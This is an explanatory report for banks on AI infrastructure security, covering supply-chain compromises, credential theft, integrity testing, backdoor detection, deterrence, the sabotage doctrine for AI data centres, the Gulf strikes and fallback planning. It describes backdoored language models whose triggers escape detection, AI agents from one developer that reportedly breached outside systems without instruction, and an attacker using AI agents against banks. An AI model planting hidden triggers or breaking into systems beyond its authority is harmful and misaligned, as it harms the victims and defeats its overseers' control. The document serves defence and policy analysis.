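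PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package together with its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the hash no longer matches and the installation stops. PyPI also suggests waiting before installing a new release, for example for three days, so that other people have time to find malicious code. But a waiting period can delay urgent fixes, which the NCSC wants firms to install within hours. A bank can install verified security updates without the wait if it tests them first.

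A signature would not have solved the problem, because it proves who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the issuer's system was clean. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published another malicious version, according to LiteLLM (2026). The company announced that it had contained this attack on the same day, so a three-day wait would have protected users in both March and October.

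### Keys and access tokens held by AI tools

AI tools need credentials to reach other systems. These are usually keys or access tokens, which are strings of characters that let a program connect without a person logging in. A gateway such as LiteLLM may hold a key for every AI provider a bank uses, along with database passwords. Anyone who copies a key can use it from elsewhere until it expires or the bank cancels it, and the activity may look like the tool's normal work.

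The damage depends on what the stolen key permits. If the thief can only use it to send questions to a model, they can run up a bill or try to extract customer data from the bank's tuned version. If the key gives write access to the document store, they can poison the documents there. With a developer's key for publishing software, they can release a malicious version of a package, steal keys from the people who install it, and use those keys to repeat the process. PyPI describes this cycle in its account of the March attacks.

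Keys can also leak without a break-in. Six days before the March attack, LiteLLM reported that a fault in its logging could copy customers' keys in readable form into usage records and monitoring tools. Anyone with access to those records could have used the keys.

To limit the harm, a bank can give each tool its own key with only the permissions it needs, and separate permission to read documents from permission to change them. It can also remove keys from logs automatically and keep a list of the keys each tool holds, so that staff can cancel them all quickly. Access tokens that expire within minutes leave a thief little time to use them. LiteLLM had adopted short-lived tokens for publishing after the March attack, but they could not prevent the October attack, which came through the release system.

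### Checking integrity step by step

No single check covers all four routes, so a bank needs a routine that it repeats at every change.

1. **Record the origin.** For each model, dataset, document and package, write down the source, the version, the date and the person who approved it. The record should cover settings as well, since lowering the score at which the bank blocks a payment has much the same effect as a backdoor.
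2. **Hash and sign.** Calculate a hash of each file on arrival, sign the list of hashes, and have the production system refuse any file that does not match. The signing key belongs on a system that the people and programs who train the model cannot reach.
3. **Keep known-good copies.** Store the model, its training data, the document store and the software together, where the service's ordinary administrators cannot alter them. Several dated copies are better than one, because poison planted in March will be in every copy made since.
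4. **Run a fixed set of test cases before and after each change.** The set should stay out of the training data, and few people should be able to see it. Someone who knows the cases can build a backdoor that avoids them.
5. **Compare the results,** both with the previous version and with the oldest trusted one. If each monthly update adds 0.3 percentage points of errors, every step may look harmless, but the total after a year is 3.6 points.

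The bank cannot hash a model that an AI provider hosts, because it does not have the file. It can ask the provider to keep the bank on a named version. It can also run the test cases on a schedule, as well as whenever the provider announces a change, in case the provider makes other changes without announcing them.

### How many test cases are enough

Suppose that the fraud model scores 2% of payments wrongly and a bad update raises this to 3%. With 200 test cases, the bank would expect four errors before the update and six after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Statisticians often accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of noticing a real change. If the bank draws a fresh sample each time, the number of cases it needs in each sample is approximately

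n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates before and after, and 7.84 follows from the two chosen risks. Here, n is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001, or about 3,800.

The bank usually needs fewer cases if it uses the same ones both times, because it can ignore every case whose result stays the same. The share of cases whose result changed in either direction then replaces the expression in square brackets.

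| Test | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Fresh sample each time | 3,800 before and 3,800 after |
| Same cases, with 1% newly wrong and none newly right | About 800 |
| Same cases, with 2% newly wrong and 1% newly right | About 2,350 |

Fraud detection needs its own test set because, if one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 3,800 payments would include only about four frauds. The model probably also makes more errors on frauds than on payments in general. If it misses 20% of frauds, detecting a rise to 21% would take about 25,500 known frauds in each fresh sample.

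### Why a targeted backdoor can pass the test

These calculations assume that the extra errors are spread across the test cases, but a backdoor causes errors only in cases that match its trigger. Suppose the trigger is a payment that involves a ticket seller and an amount ending in 37 pence, and one in 100,000 of the bank's known frauds matches it. A set of 25,500 frauds would have a 22% chance of including a match. To have a 95% chance, the bank would need about 300,000 frauds, and the single extra miss would be hard to notice among the 60,000 that the model misses anyway. Genuine payments that match the trigger would not expose the backdoor, because approving them is correct.

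Searching for the trigger directly is difficult too. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models to test detection methods. One type labels harmful messages "unsafe" but switches to "safe" if they contain the word "pls", which is close to how a backdoored fraud model would behave. The models still performed well on ordinary tasks. Three methods that search for a trigger mathematically never found the planted one.

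The researchers had more success with a simpler method. They tried about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, on around 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they set off the bad behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves. Testing single tokens takes about 3.6 million runs, and testing every pair would take 86 billion. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also found a warning sign, which is that some poisoned models had become unusually easy to jailbreak.

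The same approach is more practical for a small fraud model, whose inputs are mostly numbers and categories. Testers can take 100 known frauds and change two features at a time, looking for a sudden drop in the score. With 500 types of merchant and 100 possible endings in pence, they would have 5 million payments to score, which would take under ten minutes on a server handling 10,000 a second, but they would first have to think of varying the pence.

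A bank can also limit the loss from an undiscovered trigger by keeping some rules outside the model. If the ticket seller in the example were a new merchant, and a fixed rule limited new merchants to £2,000 a day until staff had reviewed them, the criminals would get £2,000 a day through the merchant instead of £8,000.

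## Deterring attacks on AI infrastructure

A limit that cuts the criminals' takings from £8,000 a day to £2,000 also gives them a reason to try another bank. This is a small example of deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than they gain. The limit stops anyone who reaches it, but whether it deters an attacker depends on what that attacker wants, fears and believes.

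### Four ways to discourage an attacker

The political scientist Joseph Nye described the options for deterring cyberattacks in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). One is deterrence by denial, which makes an attack likely to fail, or to achieve little if it succeeds. Banks, AI providers and cloud companies can all use it. A tested fallback is a form of denial, because an extortionist gains little by stopping a service that the bank can restore in an hour.

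Deterrence by punishment threatens attackers with consequences after an attack, such as prosecution, sanctions, or a cyber or military response. Governments hold almost all of these powers. The response need not resemble the attack, so a state that hacks a data centre might face trade sanctions.

Shared dependence, which Nye calls entanglement, restrains an attacker who would also suffer from the damage. In 2009, China's army urged the government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for arms sales to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out how much this would cost China, and the government sided with the bank. Such ties take years of trade and investment to develop.

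Agreed norms can also deter attacks, because breaking them damages the attacker's reputation. States make these norms, though companies and researchers can propose them. Some theorists would use the word "deterrence" only for denial and punishment, but Nye considers this mainly a question of terminology.

Whether any of these works on a given attacker depends on whether someone can identify it, whether the cost would outweigh the gain, and whether it believes the threat. Denial and entanglement can work without identification. For an attacker interested only in money, the rest comes down to simple arithmetic. The attack is worth trying if

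s × G > w + p × L

where s is the chance of success, G the gain, w the cost of trying, p the chance of punishment as the attacker sees it, and L the loss that punishment would bring.

Suppose a criminal has a 10% chance of making $50,000 from a break-in, and each attempt costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's test. The expected gain is $5,000 per attempt. If the bank's defences cut the chance of success to 1%, the expected gain is still $500, about three times the cost. The criminal would lose money on average only if the chance of success fell below 0.34%. But a 1% chance of a prison sentence that the criminal would pay $1 million to avoid adds an expected cost of $10,000, which exceeds the $5,000 expected gain even under the weaker defences.

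Real attacks on banks cost more than runs in an unmonitored test network, and few criminals calculate like this. Still, the example shows a weakness in Nye's argument that defences discourage attackers by using up their time and resources. With AI agents, attackers need much less of both. Good defences still stop attacks and send some criminals elsewhere, but they may no longer reduce the number of attempts by much.

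### How well this works on different attackers

| Attacker | Can someone identify it? | Would the cost outweigh the gain? | Would it believe the threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Often, but slowly | Only if arrest is likely or the defences spoil the profit | Seldom, if they live where the police leave them alone |
| A state in peacetime | Usually well enough for a government to act | Yes for a state with much trade to lose, less so for an isolated one | For a devastating attack, yes; for a minor one, often not |
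| A state at war | Usually at once | Seldom, if its enemies are already bombing it | Yes, but the threat adds little |
| An AI agent acting without instruction | If its developer or operator kept logs | Any penalty falls on a company or a person | The agent may not take threats into account at all |

Prosecution works best against people the police can reach. In May 2026, two American men each received 18 months in prison for running "laptop farms", homes full of company laptops that let North Koreans pose as remote workers in the United States. Their separate schemes placed workers at nearly 70 companies and earned North Korea more than $1.2 million, according to Fortune (2026). The prison terms may discourage other Americans from helping, but they did not punish the North Korean workers or the government that took their pay.

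North Korea is also the hardest state to restrain through shared dependence, because it has few economic ties to lose. In a summary of its report on threats to financial services, CrowdStrike (2026) attributes a $1.46 billion cryptocurrency theft to a North Korean group and calls it the largest single financial theft reported. The thieves got in through tampered software from a supplier. Years of sanctions had not deterred theft on this scale, and may have increased the country's need for the money.

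Punishment seems to have had more effect on China. In May 2014, the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing companies' secrets. China at first responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues. In the summer of 2015, the United States signalled that it might impose sanctions, and that September President Xi agreed that neither government would steal intellectual property for commercial gain. Nye credits the threat with changing China's stated policy, but leaves open whether its behaviour would change permanently.

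Threats of retaliation are less convincing against attacks that disrupt without destroying. Some analysts believe that Iran disrupted US banks' websites by flooding them with traffic in 2012 and 2013, in response to the Stuxnet sabotage of its nuclear programme. A government is unlikely to go to war over a bank's website, and the attacker knows this. The threat is more believable if an attack would wipe out a country's payment records. A bank can therefore expect its government's threats to protect it more against a catastrophe than against temporary disruption.

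Deterrence theory fits AI agents worst. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no person had decided on the attack and weighed the consequences. Australia disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health statistics portal in June, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*. Fines or lawsuits might persuade the companies that build and run agents to restrain them, because the companies fear losses, but a bank can use only denial against the agent itself.

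### What investigators could establish about the South Korean bank hack

From late September 2026, an attacker stole customer data from several South Korean banks. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 customers affected, KB Kookmin 119 and Hana 89. At least nine banks have either disclosed that they were targeted or been named as targets in local media. On 7 October, CrowdStrike published an analysis that gave investigators unusually detailed leads.

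The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese open-source agent that tests networks for weaknesses by querying an outside language model. For this, the attacker mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, along with two other models through Claude Code, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The compromised systems included one bank's loan-enquiry service for brokers and another's mobile system for staff.

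| What investigators wanted to know | Evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines? | 28 internet addresses, a main server in Hong Kong and another that ran ARTEX | Most of the addresses only hid the attacker's tracks |
| Which language? | Prompts in Chinese and a Chinese tool | CrowdStrike has moderate confidence in a Chinese speaker |
| Why? | Questions about where to sell stolen Korean data | Probably money |
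| Who? | A CV drafted with AI, giving an age, a university and a city in Guangdong | Nobody has verified it |
| On whose behalf? | Nothing public | Police are considering both an individual and a group |

The CV is the most specific clue but also the least reliable. The attacker first gave a birth date of September 2007, which would make them 19, and later an age of 26, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). A 19-year-old might add a few years to look more experienced, but the whole profile could also be invented. A man who answered a call to a phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter.

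The Chinese tool is weak evidence of the attacker's nationality because anyone can download it. The Chinese-language prompts are somewhat better evidence, although an impostor could have written them. CrowdStrike did not attribute the attack to any group it tracks, and nothing it published points to the Chinese government. China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the case and opposed all cyberattacks, according to TRT Haber's *Güney Kore bankalarına yönelik siber saldırılarda yapay zeka ajanı kullanıldı*.

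The hackers' theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase shows why that restraint is sensible. Many people blamed Russia, but retaliation against its government would have punished the wrong party. By 2015, the US Justice Department had identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American who lived in Moscow and Tel Aviv.

The certainty needed about who was behind an attack depends on the response. Banks can block the servers and fix the flaws without knowing who was responsible. Police need a named person and admissible evidence, and in this case they would also need China's help, since Chinese law bars the extradition of Chinese citizens. Sanctions against a state would require evidence of its involvement, and a military reply would require near-certainty. The public evidence in October was enough to support blocking the servers, fixing the flaws and a police enquiry, but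 nothing stronger.

Nye argues that partial attribution can still deter, because attackers never know how much investigators have found out. AI tools may increase that uncertainty. In this case, the best leads came from the attacker's own sessions with an AI coding tool, which recorded plans that a hacker working alone might never have written down. But because of AI, investigators can no longer take simultaneous attacks on many banks as a sign of a large, organised group. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers says one person can now attack many targets in a very short time.

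### The proposal to deter by threatening sabotage

States might also attack AI data centres to stop a rival from becoming too powerful. The best-known version of this idea comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Their argument has four steps:

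1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether it goes well or badly.
2. Rivals will not rely on promises of good behaviour, so they will want to disable the project before it succeeds.
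3. They can probably do so. Large data centres stand above ground, within reach of missiles, and depend on power, cooling, software and staff that an enemy can attack. Putting one underground could take three to five times as long as an ordinary build and bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars.
4. Each state will expect this and hold back from a bid for dominance. The result is a stalemate, which gives states time to negotiate inspections.

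Hendrycks and colleagues set out an escalation ladder that starts with spying and moves to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. It then rises to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations, physical attacks on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. They consider physical attacks probably unnecessary and recommend that states prepare better cyberattacks to avoid needing them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed in 2023 that countries with a treaty to halt advanced AI should be willing, as a last resort, to enforce it with an airstrike on a data centre.

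A state can only stop a dangerous project it recognises in time. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that satellites and customs records reveal chips and buildings, but not a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised US officials in January 2025 partly because it needed less computing power than they expected. A false alarm would also be dangerous. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack.

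Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their doctrine, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. Both points are reasonable, but the doctrine also encourages states to prepare attacks and keep them ready, which makes a false alarm more likely to lead to an attack.

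**Red lines.** In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable event to respond to, whereas AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, where AI systems design their successors without people. David Abecassis objects that the step from there to superintelligence might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say months to years, and that vague threats can work anyway. They cite the US power grid, which no cyberattack has taken down even though the US government has never said exactly how it would respond.

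The grid is weak evidence that threats deter attacks, since nobody knows whether rivals held back because of the threat, because the attack was difficult or because they saw no benefit. AI companies may also move from partly to fully automated research in small steps, leaving outsiders little sign of when research becomes fully automated.

In the nuclear stand-off, each side could still retaliate after being hit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models how this discourages a first strike. If a strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's weapons, and retaliation would cause damage D, then striking makes sense only if the prize is worth more than D × (1 − π) / π, leaving aside the cost of the strike itself. At a 10% chance of success, the prize would have to be worth more than nine times the damage. The paper assumes that the loser of an AI race could not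 strike back at all, which makes acting first more attractive.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that their doctrine relies on acting before the rival succeeds, and say that critics should not judge it by the rules of retaliation. They add that the doctrine does not require attribution, since a state may hesitate to build something that anyone might sabotage. But the victim would then have to guess who was responsible, and might retaliate against the wrong country.

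Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a more basic problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up a project is left about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage, so the threat may give it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a state that carries on would have to spend heavily on protection, and that threats aimed at the riskiest methods might steer it towards safer ones. Steering states towards safer methods is a more modest and more plausible aim than preventing superintelligence.

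Defending AI projects successfully could also make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking, only the threat of missiles would remain. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union once agreed to limit missile defences. This conflicts with the effort to reach SL5, which is meant to keep out the most capable states.

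Arnold expects many laboratories at many sites to share the work of developing AI, which would leave a saboteur with no single target. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large buildings. That is a good answer for now, at least for training. If development comes to need less concentrated computing, the original proposal relies on AI inspectors that could check a site without revealing its secrets, though it describes these as speculative.

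Two RAND papers propose resilience instead of sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests discouraging conflict by making the AI industry harder to disrupt and by preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Banks would benefit from either approach, because cloud services that could withstand a state's attack would also withstand many lesser ones.

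### What sabotage would mean for banks

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want states to attack everyday services. They recommend building large AI data centres far from cities and sharing enough information for states to spare sites that only run consumer products. A small fraud-detection model in a conventional data centre would therefore be an unlikely target.

The bank could still suffer because it shares other layers of infrastructure with the target. A cyberattack on a power station cuts power to every building the station supplies. An attack on the cloud company's control plane might interrupt service for customers in several zones, including those who use no AI. Even if the attackers did little damage, the company might shut down parts of its network to look for them.

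If a rival state covertly corrupted a training run so that the finished model performed poorly, the AI provider might not notice and might sell the model to a bank anyway. The new version would make slightly more mistakes than the old one, and the bank's fixed test cases might catch the increase.

A bank can ask its cloud providers whether the systems serving the bank share a site, a power supply or administrator accounts with systems that train the most advanced AI models. If they do, a second site with no such links to the training systems is more useful than another availability zone nearby.

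### The Gulf strikes as evidence

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 provide little evidence about the sabotage proposal, because Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. It was also already at war with the United States and Israel, which had begun attacking it on 28 February, so it already faced most of the punishment that either could threaten.

RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia, considers it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose. It suggests three motives: to hurt investment in the Gulf and the American technology companies behind it, to learn about or damage military systems, and to disrupt daily life. Jarnecki and Sylvia doubt that Iran knew whether the buildings held any military work. If they are right, Iran attacked mainly to send a message, and meant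 to disrupt civilian life.

Shared dependence did not restrain Iran either. Because of years of sanctions, Iran relied little on the Gulf's American-run cloud services, and it lost almost nothing except the drones by damaging them. A state whose own banks used the same services might have hesitated.

The strikes show that a state will hit commercial data centres once a war has started, but not that deterrence fails in peacetime. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects such attacks to become more common, in the Middle East and elsewhere (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

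Attackers' choice of targets also affects which fallback would protect a bank. After the strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. A Gulf bank that moved from Amazon to Microsoft within the region would still have depended on a listed company. It would have been better protected by moving its systems farther from the war.

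### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of war divides objects into military objectives, which armed forces may attack, and civilian objects, which they may not. A military objective must both make an effective contribution to military action, by its nature, location, purpose or use, and be something whose destruction would offer a definite military advantage at the time. The definition comes from a 1977 treaty that Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined, but it binds them as customary law, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

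A data centre that processes military intelligence or runs targeting software would normally meet both conditions, but one that only runs banks' systems would not. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Iranian state media reported that the strikes were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy forces. Just Security points out that an attacker has to establish that role before it strikes.

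No public evidence shows that any army was using these buildings. The United States normally requires cloud companies to keep its government data within its borders or on its own military bases. If the buildings had no military use and were not nearly certain to gain one, the strikes were illegal. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls them likely war crimes.

Lawyers disagree about some points that matter to a bank in a shared building.

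| Question | One view | Another view |
|---|---|---|
| Does a military contract make the building a target? | No, the building itself has to serve the military, now or almost certainly in future (Just Security) | A contract for the equipment's military use can be enough to show intended future use (Lieber Institute) |
| Does it matter that copies of the military data exist elsewhere? | Striking one copy still gives an advantage, but a smaller one (Just Security) | Copies may remove the advantage, and with it the right to attack (Lieber Institute) |
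| Do the civilian servers in the building count as collateral damage? | No, if the building is one indivisible target (United States and Israel) | Yes, the attacker has to weigh them against the advantage (Red Cross) |

*Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, gives the personal views of Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu. Their reading of future use would expose many more commercial data centres to attack, since the largest American cloud companies all have Pentagon contracts. They stress that each case must still meet the other condition, a definite advantage.

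Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 servers in a hall do military work and the rest serve banks and shops. Under the US and Israeli view, the attacker could ignore the 950 civilian servers when judging whether the harm was excessive. Under the Red Cross view, the attacker would have to count them and choose a more precise method if one were feasible, such as a cyberattack on the 50 military servers. Under both views, the rule counts only deaths, injuries and damage to objects, so a week without card payments for the banks' customers would probably not count unless it led to one of these. Whether lost data counts as a damaged object is still in dispute.

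A bank may have to bear its own losses even if an attack was unlawful. Tech Policy Press describes an old case in which a telegraph company sought compensation from the United States for property destroyed in Cuba during the Spanish-American War. The tribunal rejected the claim, partly because the company's concession required it to carry official Spanish messages. A cloud company with military customers could face the same argument. Many insurance policies also exclude war.

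The digital-rights group SMEX argues that data centres should not be lawful targets, and that governments, operators and tenants should take precautions to prevent them from becoming lawful targets. The most obvious precaution would be to move military work into separate buildings. This would help only if the enemy knew about it, and RUSI notes that large cloud companies do not publish who their customers are or where those customers' work runs.

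### A norm against corrupting financial data

In peacetime, norms may protect banks better than the law of war does. Nye argues that states cannot usefully ban cyber weapons, because a weapon may differ from an ordinary program by only a single line of code. States can more easily agree to leave certain targets alone. In 2015, a United Nations expert group that included the main cyber powers recommended that states not damage infrastructure that serves the public, and G20 leaders endorsed its report.

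In March 2017, Tim Maurer, Ariel Levite and George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment proposed a narrower rule for finance. States would promise not to manipulate the integrity of financial institutions' data and algorithms, and to help one another when such manipulation occurred. Because the proposal covers algorithms, it would arguably protect a fraud-detection model's weights as well as a bank's ledger. The G20's finance ministers warned about malicious attacks on financial services that month, but did not adopt the proposal.

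The proposal has a good chance of restraining states that depend on the financial system. A government with large reserves abroad needs to trust ownership records, and false entries could spread from one bank to many others before anyone noticed. The proposal would do less to restrain North Korea and nothing to restrain criminals.

The norm also leaves out most recent attacks. The thefts in South Korea breached confidentiality, and the strikes in the Gulf destroyed buildings and data without falsifying any records. A state could obey the norm and still spy on a bank or shut it down. The narrow wording is probably deliberate, because few governments would give up spying on banks, which helps them trace terrorists and enforce sanctions. Enforcing the norm would also be difficult because careful tampering can look like an ordinary error, and an attack that nobody notices does not harm a state's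 reputation.

### What a bank can do itself

A bank that breaks into a server to delete its own stolen data would usually be committing a crime in the United States, Britain and most other countries. Their computer misuse laws forbid unauthorised access and make no general exception for victims.

Striking back would also be risky. Most of the 28 addresses in the South Korean case served to hide the attacker, and attackers often hijack such machines without their owners' knowledge. A bank that struck back might knock out a hospital's server, destroy evidence the police needed, or provoke a state that could do it far more harm. A foreign government might also mistake the bank's action for an attack by the bank's own country.

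Inside its own network, a bank can hunt for intruders, set up decoy accounts that no genuine user would touch, and cut off stolen credentials. It can also pass the attacker's code to software makers and other banks. If they fix the flaw it exploits, the attacker loses a tool that may have been expensive to develop. Nye describes this as a form of punishment that doesn't require knowing who attacked.

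Banks can also make prosecution more likely by preserving network logs, copies of affected machines and records of any AI agents' activity, all with exact times. The agents' records are especially important because investigators have to establish whether a person ordered the agents' actions. Recruiters can reduce the risk from laptop farms by checking that a remote employee is the person they interviewed and that the laptop is where the employee claims to be.

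Reducing what criminals can gain from an attack deters those who do not fear arrest. A bank can delay large transfers to new recipients, so that staff have time to stop a theft. It can also delete customer data that it no longer needs. If Shinhan's compromised system had held no income figures or loan limits, the thief would have had less to sell.

Defences deter attackers only if the attackers know about them. A bank might therefore announce that it regularly practises restoring its payment services from isolated copies, but keep the location of the copies and the order of the recovery steps secret. An extortionist who believed the announcement would have less reason to choose that bank. But the claim has to be true, because an attacker who tests it and finds it false will learn that the bank has no alternative to paying the ransom.

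## Deciding how long a service may stop and building the fallback

Before a bank can truthfully say that it can restore its payment services, it has to decide how quickly it must do so. That depends on the harm an interruption causes. Suppose a bank uses a fraud model to screen card payments, a credit model to decide on loan applications, and a language model from an AI provider to answer customers in a chat window. The fraud model can stop for minutes, the credit model for hours and the language model for days.

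### Setting the impact tolerance

An impact tolerance is the longest disruption to an important business service that a firm has decided it can bear. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, requires a bank to set it at the point where further disruption would threaten the bank's soundness or, for some firms, the country's financial stability. Banks that also answer to the Financial Conduct Authority set a separate tolerance based on that regulator's aims, which include protecting consumers.

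To set the limit, staff suppose that the service is down for a certain time, work out the consequences, and lengthen the time until the consequences become unacceptable. They ignore the cause and probability of the outage, so nobody can argue for a generous limit by saying that the outage will never happen. The limit also has to hold at the busiest times.

Suppose the bank handles 3,000 card payments a minute at its peak. A ten-minute stop would fail 30,000 payments and embarrass the bank. A thirty-minute stop would fail 90,000, and many shoppers have no other card with them. The board might set the tolerance at 30 minutes. It also needs a limit on the number of failed payments, because a fault that stops one payment in ten would fail 90,000 in five hours at peak without ever taking the service down completely. UK regulators found that the more advanced firms already use measures such as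 value, volume and type of payment alongside duration, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish effective practices on cyber response and recovery capabilities* (2025).

For loans, the board might choose eight hours, since most applicants can wait until the end of the day but some would lose a house purchase by waiting longer. Customer chat may not count as an important business service, but the bank can give it a limit of three days, provided that the phone lines work. Three days is far too long if the same language model also sorts incoming calls, because both could fail together. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to consider related services that could fail at the same time, and ADCB's customers in Abu Dhabi lost the app and the contact centre at once.

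### From the tolerance to recovery time and recovery point

The recovery time has to be shorter than the tolerance, because staff also need time to notice the failure, decide what to do and check the restored system. CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), guidance from two international bodies for payment systems, clearing houses and similar infrastructure, includes a standard term for the checking stage, "work recovery time". The sum is simple:

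recovery time = tolerance − detection − decision − checking

| | Card-fraud screening | Credit decisions | Customer chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 30 minutes | 8 hours | 72 hours |
| Noticing the failure | 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Deciding to switch | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Checking afterwards | 10 minutes | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Recovery time | 12 minutes | 4.5 hours | 60 hours |
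| Recovery point | 1 minute | 30 minutes | 1 day |

The recovery point, or limit on lost data, should be set separately from the limit on downtime. If a thief tries a stolen card every 20 seconds, a fraud model that has lost the last five minutes of card history will miss 15 attempts that should have raised the fraud score. With a one-minute gap, it will miss three. The bank should aim to lose none of the ledger of approved payments, because it records money the bank owes to shops.

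For loans, the limit depends on how many lost applications staff can re-enter. If 400 applications arrive each hour and staff can re-enter 200 during the two hours of checking, the bank can lose up to half an hour of applications. Chat customers can repeat a question the next day, but a report of a lost card should go straight into the main systems, where the stricter limits apply.

These limits assume that the restored service is safe to use. When a bank cannot be sure of its data, the Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that continuing may do more harm than stopping, and it does not want banks to restart too early to meet a tolerance. CPMI-IOSCO similarly warn that a market infrastructure that meets the two-hour target for restoring critical operations may also restore the weakness that let the attacker in.

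### Five fallbacks compared

The entries below are rough estimates for the example bank. Switching times and costs depend heavily on what a bank has already built.

| Fallback | Time to switch | Running cost | Loss of quality | Testing beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older rules or a simpler model | Under a second, if built into the application | Low | Large for fraud, moderate for credit, severe for chat | Replay recent cases and count the errors |
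| Second AI provider | Minutes if connected, otherwise weeks or months | Low when idle, higher with reserved capacity | Usually small, with occasional odd answers | Full set of test conversations, repeated when either model changes |
| Open-weight model on the bank's machines | Minutes if loaded, hours if not | High, because expensive chips sit idle | Small to moderate | The same conversations, plus tests under full load |
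| Second region or cloud | Minutes if running, hours or days if staff must build it | Up to double the hosting bill | None, if the same model runs there | A complete switch there and back |
| Manual work | Up to an hour in office hours | Low until needed, apart from training | Sound decisions, but few of them | Timed drills without the usual systems |

For card payments, only a fallback that starts automatically is fast enough. The payment application can apply a short list of fixed rules whenever the fraud model does not respond in time. Suppose a bank handles two million payments a day, averaging £80, and one in 1,000 is fraudulent. Attempted fraud then totals £160,000 a day. If the model misses 20% of frauds and the rules miss 50%, using the rules costs the bank an extra £48,000 a day, or £2,000 an hour. If the rules also wrongly stop 4% of genuine payments where the model stops 2%, about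 1,700 more customers an hour have a payment refused. If the bank declined every payment, it would refuse about 83,000 an hour.

The rules are therefore a good fallback for an afternoon, but over a month the extra fraud would reach £1.4 million, even if criminals did not notice the change. A copy of the fraud model in a second region should take over well before a month has passed. Keeping the copy loaded there costs little because the model is small.

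Manual review alone could not keep up with loan applications. If 400 arrive each hour, twenty underwriters who each decide four an hour can handle 80, and 2,560 would be waiting after eight hours. If an older scoring formula could settle the clearest 70% of cases, the underwriters would get 120 an hour, and the backlog after eight hours would be 320, or about four hours' work. This combination meets the tolerance for urgent applicants if staff take their applications first.

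Chat has the most fallback options. Suppose a second AI provider charges 5p a conversation and the bank has 20,000 conversations a day. Three days on the fallback would cost £3,000. Two servers able to run a good open-weight model might cost £300,000 a year, even if they were never needed. On these figures, the second provider is the better choice for chat alone, but the servers make sense if they also do other work or if the bank wants to keep chat running after losing every outside provider. Regulators may also care which open-weight model the bank picks. Khaleej Times reports that US supervisors have been asking banks whether they use AI developed in China.

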